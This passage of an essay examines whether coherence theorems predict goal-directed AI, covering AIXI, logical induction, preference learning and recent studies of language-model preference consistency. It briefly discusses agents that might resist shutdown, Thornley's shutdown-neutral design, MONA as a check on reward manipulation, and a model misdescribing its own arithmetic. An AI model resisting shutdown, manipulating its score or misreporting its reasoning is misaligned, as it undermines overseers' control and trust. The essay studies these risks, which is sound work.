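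This weaker conclusion may be enough for some arguments about safety. According to one comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, the usual prediction is that AI systems will be consistent enough that people can't rely on their inconsistency to shut them down. Bales's objections don't rule this out, but they do count against using the full set of axioms to predict exactly what an AI system will do.

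### Utility functions over whole histories

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that even a perfectly consistent agent needn't pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch. Let h be a complete history of the world, and define

U(h) = 1 if the robot twitches throughout h exactly as it actually does, and 0 otherwise.

The robot maximises this utility function without seeking money or computing power. The same construction works for any behaviour, so the fourth step of the predictive argument doesn't follow from the third.

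AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, gives a more familiar example. A traveller pays an airline to fly her away and back home. The airline could claim to have pumped money out of her, although she was paying for a trip she wanted.

Shah's point weakens the as-if description most, because a description that fits every possible agent gives no information about any of them. The description can still be useful if it is short. With 100 possible outcomes, describing an arbitrary chooser could take a separate entry for each of the 4,950 pairs, while a consistent chooser's preferences fit in one ranked list of 100. If she also satisfies the axioms about gambles, 100 utilities determine her choice between any two of the infinitely many gambles over those outcomes. By contrast, writing down the twitching robot's utility function requires recording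 every twitch.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument but claims that it misses an important connection between consistency and goal-directed behaviour. Simplicity could connect the two. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed testing whether a system is easier to explain as an agent pursuing a goal or as a device that turns inputs into outputs. With such a test, evidence can count against describing a system as if it pursued a goal.

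Defenders of the prediction respond that training won't produce strange utility functions over histories. Developers usually reward results, so a system that keeps returning to where it started scores badly, and training changes it.

The response about training is plausible, and Shah himself thinks that people are likely to build goal-directed systems. But the premise that results matter to the system then rests on facts about training, and the theorems contribute little. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also notes that the pressure towards consistency may not apply to systems that have no preferences their own choices could frustrate.

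### Choosing a different design

None of these objections shows that expected utility is a bad design target. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Naudé (2023) treats expected utility as one candidate for the decision theory that engineers should build into AI systems. He suggests that it can help with problems such as unstable utility functions.

Engineers who adopt this target still have to decide what the utility function covers. The essay *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* describes a trading agent based on a reference agent whose only goal is profit. The new agent gets a utility of 1 for copying the reference agent's trade when that trade is legal, or for making no trade when it is illegal. Anything else gets 0. The new agent maximises utility consistently, but no amount of profit would make it choose an illegal trade.

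Such designs have drawbacks. On a naive estimate, developers would have to train two agents instead of one. Profits are visible every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Training a very capable reference agent could itself be dangerous.

MONA, a 2025 method from researchers at Google DeepMind, also limits what the agent pursues. The researchers train the agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's opinion of each action, rather than on all the reward it will receive later. The agent then has less to gain from a long plan to manipulate its score. The essay on trading agents presents MONA as evidence that simple versions of the approach can work, but adds that overseers may fail to recognise a very advanced system's deception.

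In a 2025 proposal, Thornley recommends using incomplete preferences as a safety feature, by training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. The house-selling agent would prefer a sale at $16,000 to one at $15,000 if it runs until Friday in both cases. But it would have no preference between running until Friday and running until Monday, whatever the prices. It should therefore be unwilling to pay to delay its shutdown. On this approach, completeness is undesirable, and Wentworth and Lorell's argument identifies a risk, because an agent that filled the gaps in its ranking might start to resist being switched off.

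### AIXI

The best-known ideal agent in AI theory is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. Each program q gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. AIXI then follows the plan

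π* = argmax Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(π, q),

where the sum covers every program that fits its observations so far, and R(π, q) is the total future reward from plan π if q is the true program. A plan specifies what to do after every possible series of observations.

Suppose only three programs fit the observations so far, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of about 73%, 18% and 9%. If the next observation contradicts the shortest program, AIXI drops it, and the other two rise to about 67% and 33%.

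No computer can run AIXI, because some programs never finish and no general method can identify all of them. Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs up to length ℓ and gives each a limited time t. Choosing one action takes time proportional to t × 2^ℓ. With programs of up to 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ times t. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues used random sampling to build a much rougher approximation, which learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man.

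AIXI's design separates planning from goals. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes agents of this kind as fully modular, meaning that the same planner could work with any utility function. Such agents make it easy to picture arguments that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, but a trained neural network need not separate planning from goals so clearly.

AIXI depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs, so it isn't a single limit that all improving systems approach. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that, with a badly chosen language, AIXI gives most of its weight to a world in which any departure from a fixed routine means no reward ever again. It therefore never departs from the routine and never finds out that it was wrong. Its beliefs are coherent but badly mistaken, like those of the most consistent economist in the prostate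 screening study.

Bounded optimality compares only the programs a given machine can run, so the best program for the house-selling agent might be a heuristic. Comments on *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?*, a summary of Gigerenzer and Goldstein's 1996 contest, similarly suggest that early AI systems may have to use improvised shortcuts, which would give them biases of their own.

### Beliefs about mathematics

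AIXI avoids Savage's problem with the remote digit of π only because its definition assumes unlimited computation. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published logical induction, a standard for reasoners that are still working out the consequences of what they know.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A ticket pays $1 if a certain mathematical statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that statement. The reasoner revises the prices every day as it proves more theorems. The prices meet the paper's standard if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

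In a Dutch book argument, a single guaranteed loss counts as a fault. Logical induction allows some losses, as long as no fast trader can keep profiting from them forever. Such a reasoner may have to price tickets on digits of π that are too remote for it to compute yet. If no fast strategy predicts those digits better than chance, its price for each possible digit will approach ten cents, which seemed the sensible answer in Savage's example.

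Garrabrant and colleagues also found an algorithm that meets the standard. It is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees concern the long run, so the prices on any particular day could be poor. Logical induction therefore gives the limiting case a more achievable form for beliefs, but it doesn't specify how an agent should act on them.

One comment on *There are no coherence theorems* points out that, under this standard, whether reasoning counts as good depends on the traders the reasoner faces. If those traders are all slow, reasoning can meet the standard despite mistakes that a faster trader could exploit.

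### Agents inside the world

AIXI is separate from its environment, like someone playing a video game, and interacts with it only through actions and observations. A real AI agent runs on a computer that is part of the world it is trying to predict. In 2018 Abram Demski and Garrabrant used the term "embedded agency" for the problems this creates. An embedded agent is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of the world. It may meet copies of itself, change its own code or damage its own hardware. AIXI can't include an exact copy of itself among its hypotheses, because they are all computable and AIXI isn't.

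One of Demski and Garrabrant's examples shows how comparing options can go wrong. An agent that knows its own code can take $5 or $10, and decides by looking for proofs about what each choice would lead to:

1. Suppose it finds a proof that it will take the $5.
2. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is then true in standard logic, because an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true.
3. The $5 now looks better than nothing, so it takes the $5.
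4. The proof it started from was therefore correct.

Demski and Garrabrant explain that a theorem in logic allows an agent of this kind to find such a proof, even though the reasoning is circular. To calculate an expected utility, the agent needs to know what would happen if it took an action it can prove it won't take, and there is no agreed way to define this.

This is a deeper problem for the limiting case than a shortage of computing power, because a faster machine can search for more proofs but still needs a definition of the options it is comparing. The problem matters less for the prediction, since real systems can act without proving theorems about themselves.

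### Working out what people want

Ideal-agent models also describe the people an AI system is supposed to serve. If the house-selling agent is to learn what its client wants from her choices, it needs a theory of how her choices reflect her wishes. The usual theory is noisy rationality, in which people tend to pick better options but make random mistakes:

P(a) = exp(β · u(a)) / Σ exp(β · u(b)).

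Here u(a) is the value of option a to her, the sum covers all her options b, and β measures how reliably she chooses the better option. If one of two offers is worth $1,000 more to her than the other, she picks the better one 88% of the time when β is 0.002 per dollar, and 62% of the time when β is 0.0005. As β rises, her choices approach those of a perfect maximiser.

Developers often use the two-option version when they train chat assistants. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the answers. If people prefer one answer to another in 75% of comparisons, the model scores it about 1.1 points higher, because 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)) is about 0.75.

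The formula allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. If people choose longer answers because they mistake length for quality, the model will infer that they value length. Collecting more comparisons will make this inference more precise without correcting it.

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the difficulty goes beyond this particular formula. They describe a person's behaviour as the product of two things, her preferences and a planner that turns preferences into actions. Many combinations produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose a client always accepts the first offer of $15,000 or more:

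- She may want to follow this rule for its own sake, and plan perfectly.
- She may want the exact opposite, and always choose the worst action for getting it.
- She may want nothing, and follow the rule mechanically.
- She may want as much money as possible, and use the rule to save time.

Even a complete record of what she would do in every situation couldn't show which explanation is true. Choosing the simplest one doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that explanations like the first three are about as simple as any can be. The fourth, which describes both a goal and the limits on her pursuit of it, is probably more complicated.

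The difference matters to the client. Suppose the AI agent can easily find a buyer at $20,000. It will look for that buyer if it believes that she wants more money, but it will accept $15,000 if it believes that she values the rule itself.

An AI system may still be able to learn what people want, but the result shows that it needs assumptions that don't come from behaviour, such as that people rarely aim for the opposite of what they get, or that what they say about their goals is usually informative. Research on bounded rationality could supply some of these assumptions. Benthall and Lujan mention that recent alignment proposals have taken up resource rationality because people have limited cognitive abilities and may not have rational preferences. But the experiments on decision rules found large differences between people facing the same task, so a model that is right about the average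 client could be wrong about a particular client.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues argued in 2024 that an AI system should meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on, rather than take human preferences as its basic target. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and can't always rank their options. They also deny that rationality requires maximising expected utility. Under their proposal, the house-selling agent would tell buyers about subsidence even if its client preferred to hide it.

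This proposal doesn't depend on the client having a complete and consistent utility function, which is an advantage if few people have one. But someone still has to turn a standard such as "deal fairly with buyers" into decisions about particular cases. And in many choices, such as whether to accept $15,000 today or wait a month for $16,000, either option is consistent with any reasonable standard. The agent then has to work out what its client wants from only partial evidence about how she decides.

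## Measurements of how consistent AI systems are

Researchers have begun to test whether real AI systems choose like expected-utility maximisers, mostly with large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model can answer thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation, so researchers can test its consistency far more thoroughly than a person's. Most of these studies used models released between 2023 and early 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

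### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to say which outcome it preferred by answering "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), choosing the values that best fitted the answers under the formula

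P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a given point. If two outcomes are one unit apart and the square root is 1, the model should pick the better one 84% of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better in models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as the expected-utility formula requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

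Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They got such exchange rates by fitting a curve, a × ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country. Because the curve is so flat, a mild preference can produce a large ratio. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries and b is 0.46 higher for one of them. Ten lives in the less favoured country are then worth one in the other, because 0.2 × ln(10) is about 0.46. But if the square root in the formula is again 1, a model choosing between one life in each would pick the favoured country only 68% of the time.

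### Letting the model decline to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the exchange rates came from forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose the midpoint every time on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle.

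The forced choices could still matter. A manager who says she has no preference between male and female applicants may hire mostly men, and the applicants will care more about whom she hires than what she says. But a fitted utility function describes what the model does when it can't decline, and many real tasks let it decline or ask for more information.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, when asked about them in the abstract and when asked what to do in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. When the models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, agreement rose, in one case from about 0.2 to 0.7. When they could also give these answers in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many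 models.

Part of this fall comes from the method. Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers, and some models gave few other answers, so their final rankings were based on little data. "Depends" is also a sensible reply when asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. The result fits Thornley's point that an agent can leave some options unranked, and it complicates the claim that consistency rises with capability. More capable models showed better agreement when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, but capability and agreement had no clear relationship under the other two arrangements.

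### Order and averaging

GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between (A) $3,000 and (B) a car, and it still answered "A" after the researchers swapped the two. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the model was expressing indifference rather than being inconsistent, because it took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders made the utilities fit the choices much better.

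Averaging can also create a ranking where none existed. Suppose a model judges which of two actions is morally worse, with these invented results:

| | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judged worse than B | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B judged worse than C | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| C judged worse than A | 55% | 25% | 40% |

In the original order, the majority judgements form a cycle, with A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the reversed order, the cycle runs the other way. The averages give a consistent ranking of A, B, C, which the model did not follow in either order.

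Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found this effect in real models. They had GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 compare violations of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care. They gave each model 12 sets of comparisons, one for each of six severity levels in each of two orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority judgements fitted a single ranking. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases. But when they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. For three of those four, it matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

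The figure of 36 out of 60 is better than it sounds, because seven principles form 35 triples and a single circular triple makes a set fail. Choices made by coin toss would pass about once in 416 attempts. If 1% of a model's triples were circular and they occurred independently, the model would still fail about 30% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since real cycles tend to come in clusters, but it suggests that the two studies differ less in how often cycles occur than in how they handle order effects. Wasson and colleagues also read each choice from the probabilities of the first word of the answer, with no reasoning beforehand. A model that reasons first might be more consistent.

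### One ranking or several

A model could also produce cycles by switching between rankings that are each consistent, just as a company board's votes can form a cycle even though every member is consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this idea on seven open-weight models. If a model followed a single ranking with independent random slips, and picked A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this condition more often than such slips could explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

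Chawla and colleagues suggest that the separate rankings reflect the different values of the people whose writing the models learned from. That may be true of moral dilemmas, but the same method found the equivalent of nearly five rankings when a small model, OLMo 3 7B, judged which of two American cities had more people. Cities have one correct ranking by population, so gaps in the model's knowledge are a better explanation there. For Gemma 4 31B, a larger model, the method found only one ranking for cities and one for moral dilemmas, but about three for jokes.

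### Gains and losses

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages and different phrasings of the question. These checks didn't include describing the same outcome as a gain in one version and a loss in another, which often changes people's choices.

Framing also alters models' choices. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), all six models chose the safe option less often when the wording described losses than when it described gains, by between 27 and 79 percentage points. More information usually narrowed this gap. With four cards of information available, it fell from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 and from 79 to 32 for Llama 4 Maverick, but it grew from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o mini. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a logically equivalent rewording raised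 the share of responses choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%. That experiment used one fixed pair of prompts, so the size of the effect may be specific to that pair.

An expected-utility maximiser would choose the same option under two equivalent descriptions of a choice. A model can have almost no preference cycles within one set of wordings and still be very inconsistent across wordings.

### Preferences that don't motivate

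If a model really values an outcome, it might work harder to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. These utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

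Other language models judged the results without knowing which promise the writer had received. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Adding an appeal to work hard produced the better piece 77% of the time, so the models could write better and the judges could tell the difference. Models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, and that work won only 40% of comparisons against work with no sponsor.

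Zhou and Ackerman's result is good evidence that a consistent ranking needn't act as a goal in other tasks. The main objection is that the models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, but the harmful sponsors were just as fictional and still affected the work. The ranking could still matter when an agent has to choose between outcomes directly, for example when it has money to spend. The fitted utilities describe this kind of choice.

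### How much of the error is random

All these studies compare a model's choices with one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead compared repeated answers to the same question with the correct answer. They split the error into bias² and variance, as statisticians do for prediction rules, but here the variance comes from running one trained model many times rather than from training it on different samples. Their measure is

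error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose three models each estimate three times how long a house will take to sell, and the right answer is 50 days:

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58, 60, 62 | 100 | 2.7 | 102.7 | 3% |
| B | 51, 53, 55 | 9 | 2.7 | 11.7 | 23% |
| C | 35, 50, 65 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 100% |

Model A is reliably wrong, while Model C is right on average but erratic. The measure is easy to misread because a model's incoherence score can rise without its answers becoming more erratic. Model B's answers vary exactly as much as A's, and its error is far smaller, but it counts as more incoherent because it has less bias.

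Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Error-incoherence rose with longer reasoning or more actions. Since harder questions need more reasoning, they also checked whether the pattern held within each question by splitting its answers into a longer and a shorter half. The longer answers were clearly more incoherent but about equally accurate.

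This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer on runs where it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface step by step. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

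Averaging several answers divides the variance by their number. If Model B averaged four answers, its variance would fall to 0.7 and its error-incoherence to 7%, but its bias would stay the same. An agent acting in the world often can't use averaging, because it can't send the same email 30 times and keep the typical result. People are also inconsistent. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, nine radiologists who judged the same cases twice contradicted themselves around 20% of the time. Statistical models built from experts' judgements typically outperform those experts, because the models apply the same policy every time.

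Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks don't support such a broad forecast, because all of them had a clear right answer and the researchers believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve. Their measure also provides little evidence about whether AI systems satisfy the axioms of expected utility, because an agent indifferent between two options can pick between them at random without breaking any axiom.

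### Partial rules inside a network

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced which parts of Llama 3 8B and a few other language models affected the answers to short sums. Most of the accuracy came from many units that each responded to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and together made the right answer more likely. They called this a "bag of heuristics". They didn't find a general procedure like the one children learn.

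In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out its last digit. If the first pathway narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, only 95 fits both. Neither pathway can add on its own, but together they give the right answer whenever the range contains it. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the usual method of carrying the one.

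The same year, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave a tidier account. They found that three mid-sized models represented numbers as points on a spiral and added them by a kind of rotation, like moving the hand of a clock. The two accounts may describe the same networks at different levels of detail, since a number's last digit can be represented as a position on a dial with ten marks. All this work concerns short sums that a model answers immediately. A current model that writes out its working or uses a calculator may do something different.

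Networks can also learn the heuristics that psychologists describe. In 2022, Marcel Binz and three colleagues trained networks on many small problems comparing two options, and penalised the networks for complexity. Networks given the cues' order of importance came to rely on one cue, much like take-the-best. Networks given only the cues' directions weighted them equally, like tallying, and networks given neither used weighted combinations. In three experiments, people behaved much as the networks did. This is one possible explanation of where the tools in the toolbox come from, although the researchers still had to choose the problems and the penalty.

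### Learning to update like a Bayesian

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Linlu Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models revise their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated customer, then learned which one the customer wanted. An ideal Bayesian did the same task.

Suppose a customer is equally likely to care about price or speed, and that customers who care about price are three times as likely to pick a cheap, slow flight as those who care about speed. The probability that she cares about price is 75% after one such choice and 90% after two. The Bayesian model's recommendations improved steadily as it updated in this way, while the language models' recommendations improved little after the first round.

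Qiu and colleagues then trained models to copy the Bayesian's recommendations, including its mistaken early guesses. This worked better than training them on the correct answers, presumably because the correct answer in the first round depends on information that isn't available yet. The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and products, which their training hadn't covered.

The test favored the Bayesian because the researchers had given it the right kind of model of how simulated customers choose. The experiment also doesn't show what the trained networks do internally. A network could match the Bayesian by applying Bayes' rule or by using shortcuts that usually lead to the same recommendation.

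### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, from his 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. They should therefore excel at chess, whose rules never change, and struggle where the future doesn't resemble the past. Simon made a similar conjecture in 1968. In *Human and Artificial Decision Making*, Katsikopoulos (2024) quotes Simon's view that uncertainty favours robust procedures over strategies tuned to a precisely known environment.

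Older comparisons support the principle only modestly. Katsikopoulos reports that across 64 classification tasks, tallying and fast-and-frugal trees each came within half a percentage point of CART. CART did better on easy tasks and the heuristics did better on hard ones, but a hard task isn't necessarily an unstable one. Behavioral Scientist describes a review of 136 studies in medicine and psychiatry, in which algorithms beat experts in 63 and lost in eight, and adds that most such comparisons took place in stable environments.

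Forecasting tournaments are a better test because their questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have trained on the answers. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in the Metaculus Cup. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores forecasts by their squared distance from what happened, adjusted for question difficulty, so lower scores are better. In October 2025, a group of exceptionally accurate human forecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Without the adjustment, these scores would correspond to always giving the outcome that occurred a probability of about 72% and 68%, respectively. From the trend in scores, the institute projected that the models would catch up around late 2026.

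These results count against a strong version of the principle, on which complex algorithms are of little use outside stable worlds, but they don't refute a weaker one. Most tournament questions resolve within weeks or months, and usually little changes in that time. A forecaster can therefore score well without anticipating any upheaval, as the rule that repeated the last official flu figure did. A sharper test would compare language models, people and a "no change" rule only on questions where a trend broke. The organisers would have to define a break in advance to avoid choosing those questions in hindsight.

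Language models also make it harder to say what counts as resembling the past. Centuries of writing include accounts of many wars, bank runs and epidemics, so an event that is new to one country may resemble others in a model's training data. But the framing studies from 2026 show that rewording a problem can change a model's choice, even when the facts stay the same.

### Simple rules inside, an ideal model outside

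An ideal model can predict a system built from simple rules very well. Someone who assumed that Claude 3.5 Haiku did perfect arithmetic would correctly predict its answers to most short sums. The prediction would fail only when Haiku's rough estimate did not include the correct sum, and the partial rules would then predict the actual mistake. For example, if the estimate for 36 plus 59 ran from 98 to 107, the answer would be 105, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

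So a good fit is weak evidence about how a model makes its choices. In the share experiments, an observer who mistook someone using take-the-best for a Bayesian would correctly predict her choices on 112 of the 120 pairs, or 93%, about the same success rate as Zhou and Ackerman had with their fitted utilities. The tasks are very different, but the comparison shows that an observer might see accuracy above 90% if the model were following a short list of rules.

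The fit is evidence that, within one type of question, a model chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. The prediction that capable systems will pursue consistent goals needs more evidence, because it concerns situations unlike those used to fit the utilities. Researchers can test it as psychologists did with the other eight pairs of shares, by looking for cases where the ideal model and the suspected rules predict different choices. So far, when researchers have changed the wording, allowed neutral answers or offered the preferred outcome as a reward, the fitted utilities have often failed to describe the models' choices.
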